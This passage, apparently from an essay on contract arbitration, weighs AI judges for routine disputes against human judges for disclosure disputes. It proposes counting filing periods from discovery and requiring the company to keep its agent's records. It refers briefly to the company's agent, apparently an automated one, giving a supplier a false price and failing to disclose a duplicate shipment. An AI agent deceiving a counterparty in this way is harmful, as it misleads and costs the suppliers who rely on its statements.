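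An AI judge named in advance could handle routine cases cheaply, but a dispute about a failure to disclose something, such as a duplicate shipment, would probably need a human judge. Under Stone's procedure, later arbitrators must cite earlier rulings on similar contracts or explain why they differ, so a shared meaning of "deceive" could develop case by case.

None of this helps a supplier whose time to file has run out. A filing period of fourteen days from delivery would have ended in early summer, months before the former employee said anything. The supply contract should count the filing period from the day the supplier learns of the false price, and require the company to keep its agent's records for at least as long as a claim is possible.
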